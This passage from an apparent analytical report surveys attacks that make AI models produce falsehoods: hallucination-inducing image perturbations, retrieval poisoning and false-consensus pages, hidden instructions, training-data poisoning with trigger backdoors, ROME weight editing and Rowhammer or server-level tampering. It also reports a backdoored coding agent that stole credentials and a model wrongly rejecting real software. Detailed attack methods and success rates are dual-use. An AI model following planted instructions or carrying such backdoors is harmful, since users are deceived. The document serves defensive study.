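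Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, built such an attack around "attention sinks". These are tokens, often punctuation marks, to which a model pays an unusual amount of attention as it writes the rest of its answer. The researchers noticed that descriptions tend to become less accurate after such a token. Their method picks a token in the model's answer that is likely to become a sink, then adjusts the pixels so that later tokens pay more attention to it. The adjustment $\delta$ minimizes

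$$\mathcal L_{\text{attn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{emb}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert < \varepsilon.$$

The first term is small when later tokens concentrate on the chosen token, and the second is small when it carries enough general information about the whole input. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 2, 5 or 8 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness.

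The attack had a modest effect. When the four open models in the main test described unaltered images, 53% to 72% of the words they produced already belonged to hallucinated content, as judged by GPT-4. With white-box access, the attack raised this share by at most about 6 percentage points. Images made for one model sometimes worked better on another. The largest increase was 12.7 points, when images made for LLaVA-1.5 were given to Shikra, but images made for InstructBLIP had no effect on the share for LLaVA-1.5.

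The images also transferred weakly to two closed models, both now old, raising the share of hallucinated words by 3.4% for GPT-4o mini and 5.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues compared the attack with random noise on the four open models. The noise usually did little, but in one case it raised the share of hallucinated words by 5.3 points. The increases for the closed models are no larger than that, so they are weak evidence that a carefully altered image can fool a system the attacker has no access to.

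Another limitation is that the attack makes a model hallucinate more without letting the attacker choose the false details. In one example, the model described a man eating cereal as a woman holding a cereal box. An attacker could not use this method to make an analyst miss a vehicle in a photograph, but it might still make descriptions less reliable in a pipeline that processes many images from outside sources.

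Some defences against ordinary hallucination failed against these images. OPERA, a method that penalizes attention sinks, reduced the share of hallucinated words in MiniGPT-4's descriptions of unaltered images from 63% to 46%. With altered images, the share rose to 64%, about as high as with no defence.

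## Attacks through the documents a model reads

When a chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, an attacker who gets one page into the documents it searches may change its answer to an honest, well-worded question. The attacker might edit Wikipedia, set up a website or, as an insider, add a file to an organization's own records. Without retrieval, a forged report misleads the chatbot only if an official reads it and repeats its contents in a question.

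### How a planted text reaches the answer

A typical retrieval system divides its documents into short texts. A neural network converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts about similar things. When a question $Q$ arrives, the system converts it too and gives every text $T$ the score

$$S(Q,T) = \text{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big).$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the networks that convert questions and texts into embeddings, and Sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The language model receives the $k$ highest-scoring texts, where $k$ is often 5. The score reflects how relevant a text seems, so a false text can score as high as a true one.

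The attacker's text must therefore score well enough to reach the top $k$, and the model must then base its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gave each planted text one part that resembled the question and another that supported the false answer. The attacker in that study knew the question in advance but could not see the document collection or query the retrieval system or the model.

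In one test, researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. With a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rate was between 94% and 100%, depending on the set of questions.

Both parts of the text contributed to the attack's success. Texts that only repeated the question nearly always reached the model, but produced the false answer 3% of the time. Texts with only the false account produced it 69% of the time, because the system retrieved only about half of them.

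The size of the collection, 2.7 million texts, hardly matters because the model reads only the five texts the system retrieves. The five planted texts filled 96% of those places, so the model usually had almost nothing else to read. The attack weakened when the system retrieved more than five texts. It was also less effective against an agent, a model that searches in several steps and chooses its own queries, succeeding in 52% to 72% of cases.

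The simplest defences achieved little. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%, and deleting duplicate texts made no difference. Zou and colleagues also tried flagging texts to which a language model assigns low probability. This can expose gibberish, but it did little against the false accounts, which GPT-4 had written as fluently as the genuine texts.

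### One text against newer models

An attacker can get one page into a collection more easily than five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five attacks of this kind on eight models, using planted texts of at most 100 words and only questions that the model answered correctly without an attack.

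The attacks differ in how they make the false answer credible. Some simply assert it, some invent expert support, and some present it as a recent correction. The researchers' own attack names the right answer and gives a reason for rejecting it. When they removed that rejection, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

The most effective attack differed between models. GPT-5.5 was most vulnerable to text presented as an update, which succeeded in 69% to 91% of cases across three sets of questions. Text written as an instruction succeeded in 91% to 99% of cases against GPT-5.2. No attack succeeded in more than 67% of cases against the older GPT-4o, so newer models are not automatically safer. In a much smaller test, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios, of which 7 succeeded against GPT-5.3, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4.

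Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested defences on six of the models, though not on GPT-5.5. Their attacker did not know which defence was in use. An attacker who knew would pick the attack that works best against that defence, so the table gives the highest success rate that any of the five attacks achieved on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model | No defence | Reworded question | Sceptical prompt | Filtering | Voting | Memory check |
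|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 98% | 20% | 76% | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84% | 89% | 24% | 72% | 16% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 54% | 28% | 44% | 10% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 70% | 20% | 77% |

The sceptical prompt instructs the model to examine the retrieved texts critically. The filter groups the texts and discards those that conflict with the others or with what the model learned in training. In voting, the model answers separately from different groups of texts and the system combines the answers, so a planted text can affect only one vote. The memory check has the model compare the texts with what it learned in training before answering.

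Voting gave the most consistent protection, but it did worse on HotpotQA, where a question often requires facts from two articles. The best attack on GPT-5.2 still succeeded 37% of the time there. The memory check worked very well for GPT-5.2 and hardly at all for two of the other models. It would presumably help least with obscure facts, because the model has no memory to compare with the planted text.

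### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

The rates in the table come from software that counts an attack as a success if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, had another language model judge whether each response endorsed the falsehood. With one planted text and no defence, the small model Llama-3-8B mentioned the false answer on 60 of 100 HotpotQA questions but clearly endorsed it on 35. On Natural Questions the figures were 64 and 42.

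Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller gap. People who checked GPT-4's responses put the success rate at 92%, compared with 97% by the software count. With five planted texts, the model's input probably contained no competing answer, so the model was less likely to mention the false answer while rejecting it. The success rates for single-text attacks are more likely to be inflated, though nobody has rescored them.

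The choice of scoring can reverse the verdict on a defence. Dahal and Xiong calculate the net benefit as

$$N = P - J,$$

where $P$ is the share of questions on which the defence removes the false answer and $J$ is the share on which it introduces one. By the software count, filtering removed the false answer from 20 of the HotpotQA responses and introduced it into 20 others, a net benefit of zero. When the researchers read all 40 pairs of responses, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In most of the remaining cases, the defended model had mentioned the planted claim and questioned it. By the judge's count, filtering lowered endorsements from 35 to 11. Filtering may therefore be considerably better than the table suggests, even if it misled the model on a few questions that had been safe before.

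Sceptical instructions backfired in the same experiment, raising endorsements from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, whereas sceptical instructions had greatly improved GPT-5.2's results. The wording of the instructions differed, and a small model may be less able to follow them, so an agency would need to test such a prompt on the model it uses.

An attacker can also adapt by planting more texts. Voting relies on genuine texts outnumbering planted ones. With five planted texts, Llama-3-8B endorsed the false answer on 71% of HotpotQA questions under a version of voting, compared with 10% under filtering. One detector, which looks for suspicious patterns in the retrieval scores, caught 59 of 60 false answers when there was one planted text and none when there were five.

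A defence can score well by refusing to answer, because a refusal counts as a failed attack, but a system that refuses most questions is of little use. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that none of the defence papers it reviews reports how often the system refuses.

### Agents that stop checking too soon

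An agent could in principle notice a suspicious claim and look for evidence against it. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested whether agents do this on 100 research tasks. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right company, but no single document names it. *DRNOISE* then added one ordinary-looking trade article naming a different company.

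| Model | Right without the false page | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents could still access the true records. In some cases, an agent repeated the article's claim even after retrieving evidence that refuted it. Prompting the agents to verify claims helped but did not restore their accuracy.

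The mathematics in *DRNOISE* shows how a competent agent can fail like this. Suppose that refuting a claim takes $m$ further steps, and that once the agent has seen the claim, it has a probability $s$ of stopping before each step and accepting it. The probability that it repeats the falsehood is

$$1-(1-s)^m.$$

An agent that has a 20% chance of stopping at each of five required steps will fail 67% of the time, even if it always gets the right answer when it finishes. Allowing more searches does not help an agent that has already stopped. This example is constructed and does not estimate how often real agents stop.

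The tasks make the attack easier because the false page states an answer outright, while the model has to piece together the true one from records. It should be harder to mislead a model when an encyclopedia gives the answer in one sentence, but piecing together records is a large part of what people want research agents for.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models under conditions more favorable to the truth. It used four small imitation internets with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models could not rely on memory. Several articles supported each true claim, but the planted falsehood normally had only one source, which appeared at the top of the first search's results and not in later searches. GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. The agents seldom searched further when sources disagreed, and they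 remained confident in their wrong answers.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, but the *DRNOISE* results for newer models suggest that the weakness has persisted.

A page can mislead a model even if it is accurate. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's. The accuracy of Tongyi DeepResearch, a search agent, fell from 69.3% to 52.0% on one test, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. Checking each document for errors would not stop this attack.

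### Hidden instructions and false consensus

Some attempts to change what AI search tells people have worked on commercial products. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put a hidden line on his website asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Microsoft's Copilot then described him as one, according to Communications of the ACM's *When LLMs Learn to Lie*. The same article describes how Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju at Harvard changed a model's product recommendations with strings of characters that look like gibberish to a person. It also reports on a growing industry that influences chatbots with ordinary text. Profound, a startup, helps brands produce articles and social media posts that may be true but are worded to make chatbots more likely to favour those brands.

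Hidden instructions seem to work poorly against recent search agents. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The study replaced up to three of the top ten real Google results with planted ones, and counted an attack as successful when the agent recommended the attacker's product or service.

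| What the attacker planted | Average success |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| False claims hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| One page from a fake institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent sources that agree | 24.8% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

The 0.3% rate applies to a particular kind of hidden instruction, not to every instruction an attacker might plant. Instruction-style texts worked much better against GPT-5.2 in the experiments by Zhurekbay and colleagues, but the conditions were different. GPT-5.2 was not among the 13 models, and the instructions it read were in the visible text of a passage about the user's question. Recommending an unknown brand may also arouse more suspicion than giving the wrong number of episodes for a television series.

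False consensus worked because the sources looked different from one another. Success rose with the number of distinct sources, but repeating the same source added nothing, and a source's position in the results made little difference. An attacker may therefore do better by publishing three plausible sites than by trying to rank first.

The choice of model mattered even more. Across all the attacks, the success rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages would reach the search results, so these rates don't account for how hard it is to get them there.

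A prompt based on security guidelines, which told agents to scrutinize and compare sources, made the attacks succeed less often but did not stop them. Running the models inside OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, made two of them safer but raised the success rate of attacks that used fake institutions against Gemini 3 Flash by about 32 percentage points.

A suspicious model can also reject real products. In a separate test about add-on software for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw itself, which is real, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

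### A proposal tested only in a simulator

*Adversarial Hallucination Engineering*, a preprint from December 2025, applies the idea of false consensus to security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's networks for intrusions. Some of these teams use language models to sort alerts and summarize reports of new threats. An attacker might publish several documents that all describe a flaw as harmless, so that the model dismisses a real warning.

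The idea is plausible, but the numbers in the preprint are not evidence for it. It reports that the rate of fabricated statements in a "Large-70B" model rises from 12.45% with no planted documents to 61.84% with five. No language model produced these figures. The simulator calculates the probability of a hallucination with the formula

$$p_{\text{base}} + \alpha h + \beta\binom{h}{2},$$

where $h$ is the number of planted documents among the ten retrieved, and $p_{\text{base}}$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers the author chose. The last term counts pairs of planted documents. Three documents make 3 pairs and five make 10, so the finding that risk grows faster than the number of documents was built in from the start.

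The proposed defence sends a claim to a human reviewer if the model seems uncertain, the retrieved texts support the claim poorly, or the source has a bad reputation. In the preprint's simulator, this blocks about 55% of otherwise successful attacks when there are at least three planted documents, with 7% false alarms and an 8% delay. The preprint describes its absolute values as illustrative.

Chen and colleagues' experiments support the premise better, because several agreeing sources influenced real models more than a single source did. But the models were recommending products, which is a very different task from dismissing a security alert.

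### The Pravda network

The best-known case involving a state is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, traced the network's administration to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have very few readers. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, which led the nonprofit to suspect that the articles were meant for chatbots.

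Some evidence suggests that people promoting Russian narratives have this aim. John Mark Dougan, an American who moved to Moscow and runs fake local news sites, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing such narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had tested chatbots on 19 false claims linked to 167 of his sites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 32% of their answers.

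NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) then reported a similar rate for the Pravda network. Academic researchers Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), reporting a rate of 5% from their own test in April 2025.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
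| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways | 13 questions, asked repeatedly from 2 countries |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as repeating a falsehood | Stating it as fact or with only a caution | Confirming it |
| Repeated a falsehood | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Most of the disagreement is about which prompts to use and which responses to count. NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. The 33.6% figure combines all three, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user asking a neutral question would get a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for combining cases where chatbots repeated false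 claims with cases where they flagged them.

The wording of a question can have a large effect on a model's accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that leading models answered over 90% of well-formed multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly. When the questions contained false details, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 got 19%, barely better than picking one of the six options at random.

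The two studies are much closer on how often chatbots linked to the network, at 12.4% in NewsGuard's study and 8.2% in the academic one. Links are better evidence of the network's reach than repeated false claims, since a chatbot could have picked up the same claims from the state media that the network copies. That reach is modest for a network that produces millions of articles, as NewsGuard's 450 answers cited 92 different ones. A link also doesn't mean that the chatbot presented the article as true. Of the 34 answers with links in the academic study, only 4 used them to support a falsehood, though about 10 others presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

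Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. They asked three questions about widely debunked claims, and none of the 96 answers linked to the network. Five questions about details that appeared only in the network's own stories produced 20 links in 160 answers, and five adapted from NewsGuard produced 14 in another 160. They conclude that a shortage of good sources explains the results better than deliberate manipulation.

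These explanations are more compatible than the paper's title suggests. A planted page has to outscore the other pages on its subject, and in a data void there are few others. The paper says that a campaign could target such gaps, but that this one probably does not, because it translates everything in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That inference is reasonable for this network, but a more selective attacker could find an obscure question that an official is likely to ask and write the only page that answers it. Lawfare describes a method between these two, in which the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads an invented story across so many fringe sites that it eventually fills the search results.

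Both audits are small, and nearly all the links in the academic one came from Copilot. They also date from the spring of 2025, so neither measures the chatbots people use now. Because the links came from live searches, the audits provide little evidence about whether the network's articles have also affected models through training.

NewsGuard argues that blocking the network's addresses would work only temporarily, since new sites keep appearing and the original falsehoods remain available elsewhere. Models also can't be relied on to judge sources themselves. *DeepStress* (2026) made the sources that search agents retrieved look progressively less trustworthy. One agent, Search-R1, answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly at every level and abstained no more often, so it was apparently ignoring the quality of its sources. GPT-5-mini, on its low reasoning setting, became more cautious,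 abstaining on 22.5% of questions, up from 14.0%.

The alternative is to control what enters the collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists systems that check where documents came from before a model can retrieve them. An agency could go further and admit only approved sources, which would exclude the Pravda network and most other outsiders. It would also exclude true reports from sources nobody has vetted, and on an obscure subject those may be the only reports available.

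## Attacks through training data, weights and hardware

An agency that lets its chatbot read only approved documents still relies on a model that another organization trained on far more text than anyone could check, and on the computers that run the model. The training text is the easiest part for an attacker to reach, because anyone can publish a web page that a developer may later collect. To alter the weights, an attacker has to either get the agency to install a doctored copy of the model or tamper with the machine that runs the genuine one.

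### Medical misinformation in the training text

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training text to change its later answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and models trained on the result were more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts. Scores on standard language tests did not change. The review describes the attack as cheap and technically simple.

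An increase of 4.8% could harm many patients if a whole health service used the model. It is less useful to an attacker who needs one official to read one false statement, because most answers would stay the same. Planting texts for a retrieval system to find is far more precise, and Zou and colleagues used it to get their chosen answer to 97% of questions. Carew, who summarized the poisoning study for doctors, points out that it used only one training dataset.

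### Why 250 documents can be enough

To make up 0.001% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 100 million tokens of misinformation, or about 60,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attacker always needed a fixed share of the text, models with more training data would be safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this is wrong for at least some attacks. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after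 the trigger and write normally otherwise.

To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents it rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights, but only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

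In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, a trigger switched a model's output from English to German. In another, poisoned fine-tuning data made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

None of these experiments tested whether 250 documents can teach a model a false claim. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that hardly occurs in ordinary text, so the clean data contains little to counteract the behaviour attached to it. Many true documents would contradict a false claim about a president, and a larger training set would contain more of them. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore stay constant as training sets grow for claims about an obscure ship or a minor official, but not for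 claims about famous subjects. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

It is also uncertain whether the poison would survive post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish triggers survived two kinds of post-training, in models with up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that triggered behaviour was more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not planted the behaviour during pretraining. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger.

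### Getting poison in and keeping it out

Carlini and colleagues (2023), whom Souly and colleagues cite, estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set, which is 270 times the share poisoned in the medical experiment. Access to training text is therefore a smaller obstacle than delay and uncertainty. The attacker has to wait for a developer to train the next model, and he can't easily find out in advance whether the developer kept his pages or whether they will have the desired effect. If the attack works, it reaches everyone who uses the model, including people he did not mean to deceive.

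Fine-tuning requires much less text, which often comes from outside contractors. An attacker could infiltrate one of them, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how practical this is. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that poisoned fine-tuning data can manipulate both open and proprietary models on medical tasks. In earlier work, Wan and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat phrases of their choice as negative. An attacker might use this method to make a model disparage a particular company or politician.

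Developers can filter the data before training, and they have an advantage because the attacker must commit to his documents before anyone inspects them. Random tokens should be easy to find. But a fluent false report about an obscure ship looks like any other page, so a filter can reject it only if the developer has an independent source on the ship. Searching for the false statement itself may not work either, because Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) made models learn responses to specific prompts without including those responses in the training text.

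Alber and colleagues instead filtered the model's answers by comparing medical claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This is good evidence that the method works in medicine, where such databases exist. An intelligence agency would struggle to copy it, because many of the agency's questions concern matters that are secret or in dispute.

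### Falsehoods that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the testers don't know which words to type. Even a close guess may not help, since the poisoned models usually behaved normally when Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the real trigger.

The attacker also needs someone to put the trigger in front of the model at the right moment. The trigger could be the name of a ship or a treaty, which the official would type without being asked, or a phrase in a document that he pastes into the chat. Researchers have also studied triggers based on future events, which would let a backdoor stay inactive during testing.

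When the trigger is a name, a triggered falsehood is hard to distinguish from an ordinary planted one, because an ordinary false claim about a ship, for example, also appears only when someone asks about the ship. An attacker who wants to plant a single obscure falsehood may therefore not need a special trigger.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Someone who has a copy of the weights can change a fact directly, without planting any text. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats part of a feed-forward network as a lookup table. A pattern of activations $k$, which represents a subject such as a person, goes in, and a pattern that carries facts about the subject comes out. If $W$ is the matrix of weights that does the lookup, the output is $Wk$. The editor works out which output $v^*$ would lead the model to state the false fact, and replaces $W$ with a matrix that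 produces it. A simplified version is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For another subject, with pattern $k'$, the output changes by

$$\frac{k^{\top}k'}{k^{\top}k}\,(v^*-Wk),$$

which is close to zero if the two patterns have little in common. ROME itself also uses statistics about how the model represents ordinary text, in order to disturb other subjects even less.

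In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han and colleagues (2024) used fact editing to implant false medical claims in a model by altering 1.1% of its weights. They tested the method on 1,025 incorrect biomedical facts. The model repeated the false information and kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

Standard tests would miss a single edit. Even if one of the thousands of questions in AA-Omniscience concerned the altered fact, the score would hardly change.

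Questions about related facts might work better. The edit changes what the model retrieves for one subject, but the same fact may also affect what it retrieves for others. A model edited to name the wrong commander of a fleet might still describe the real commander's career correctly. Checking for such contradictions is practical for a few important facts, but an agency would have to guess which facts an attacker had changed.

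### Doctored copies of open models

An attacker who has edited a model needs people to use it. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated one way to reach them with PoisonGPT. The company used ROME to make the open model GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then posted the altered model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, cites PoisonGPT as a warning to medical researchers, who often build on models shared by others.

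In a more recent demonstration, the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 to put a backdoor in a model with 7 billion weights, according to *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, an October 2026 blog post by slabb. As a coding agent, the model handled every normal request properly but stole credentials when a trigger phrase appeared. The goal was theft rather than deception, but there is no obvious reason why a backdoor that triggers a falsehood would cost more.

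The blog post is mainly about "abliterated" models, copies altered so that they no longer refuse requests. People download these because they differ from the original, so comparing the files with the developer's own would show a difference whether or not there was a backdoor. Adapters, which are small files of extra weights that specialize a model for some task, raise a similar problem. A malicious adapter could change the answers while the main model's files remained exactly as the developer released them.

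The usual defence is a digital signature, which lets a user check that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that the platforms that host models enforce signing, alongside a common trust standard and a network for sharing threat reports. Signing should stop an impostor like the one in the PoisonGPT demonstration, provided that users check whose signature it is. It can't detect poisoning during training, because the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned weights. Trend Micro also argues that security teams should examine how models behave as well as scan their files.

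### Flipping bits in memory

Even genuine, correctly signed weights can be altered in the computer's memory while the model runs. Memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows very rapidly, causing interference that can flip bits in neighbouring rows that the program has no permission to change. The attacker needs to run a program on the same hardware as the model, which may be possible where several customers share a machine.

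*GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, describes the first such attack on the GDDR6 memory of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. The attack reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. The test used an RTX A6000, a GPU popular for high-performance computing, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

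One flipped bit can do so much damage because computers store each weight with an exponent that sets its size. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

People would probably notice such sabotage. Planting a chosen falsehood takes more control. The edits by Han and colleagues altered 1.1% of the weights, which would be 77 million numbers in a 7-billion-weight model, while a Rowhammer attacker flips individual bits and can't freely choose which ones. Researchers are working on more precise attacks. *TFL* (2026) presents a targeted bit-flip attack on a language model. *BlockJack* (2026) presents an attack on systems that several customers share. It targets the address table that serving software uses to find a conversation's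 stored intermediate results, rather than the weights.

The standard protection is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flipped ones. As *TFL* explains, it repairs only a limited class of errors. Many memory modules also refresh rows that seem to be under attack. When researchers first produced Rowhammer flips on DDR5, a newer type of main memory, they succeeded on only 1 of 10 modules. Later researchers overcame the protections and flipped bits reliably. *BlockJack* cites GPUThor, a 2026 attack on GPUs with error correction. Agencies should still use error-correcting memory because it makes attacks harder, but they can't treat the problem as solved.

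Attackers can also use Rowhammer to take over the whole host computer. In spring 2026, two teams independently did this by flipping bits in the memory of Nvidia GPUs, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both attacks worked only if the IOMMU, a protection that limits the memory each device can access, was off, as it is by default in the BIOS.

### What someone who controls the server can do

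An attacker with that much control could edit the weights deliberately instead of relying on a lucky bit flip. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, CNN, 29 October 2026) reported that the security company Eclypsium had demonstrated such an attack. Nvidia took part in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

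*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second example, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. According to the report, the attack can take less than a minute and users notice nothing.

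The attack needs a good deal of access. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of CNN's story, mentions two entry points. One is the data processing unit, from which an attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The other is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators run the server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, adds that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

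Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium says that the problem is not specific to Nvidia's hardware and that the effectiveness of security controls depends on how operators configure and use them. These positions are compatible, and the practical risk depends on how many servers run with the protections off. Judging by the BIOS default for the IOMMU, some operators may not have turned them on.

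Management controllers also have serious flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of data-centre controllers and built nine working exploits. A compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a fleet of machines.

Eclypsium sells protection for AI infrastructure, so it benefits from concern about these attacks. But two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings at CNN's request judged them credible, and the company briefed the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The precision of the attacks is harder to judge, because neither 何 nor Kalaycı names the model or gives a success rate. The examples show that an attacker can push a model towards a chosen answer, but the model that overestimated the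 risk to Taiwan might also have overestimated the risk of war everywhere else, which an analyst might notice.

### Protecting a model while it runs

Signed weights give little protection here, because software normally checks the signature before it loads the model. According to the International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium's report calls this an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the check and the contents of memory that produce the answers. Reloading the weights from a verified file should undo a change made only in memory. But an attacker who still controls the server could make the change again, and an operator who never noticed it would have little reason to reload.

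Defenders can also monitor the memory. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a malicious software module used ROME to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory. Stojaczyk and Tinoco say that security tools that monitor only the main processor miss this kind of attack, but that their company's sensor caught it by tracing each GPU operation back to the code that launched it. The test is a vendor's demonstration of its own product. The method might also miss changes made through a data processing unit, which wouldn't need to launch a GPU operation.

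Confidential computing tries to keep out all other software by running the model in a protected area of the hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains how this can keep users' data and a model's weights secret even from the company that operates the servers. Although the aim is secrecy, blocking other software from the protected memory should also make the weights harder to alter.

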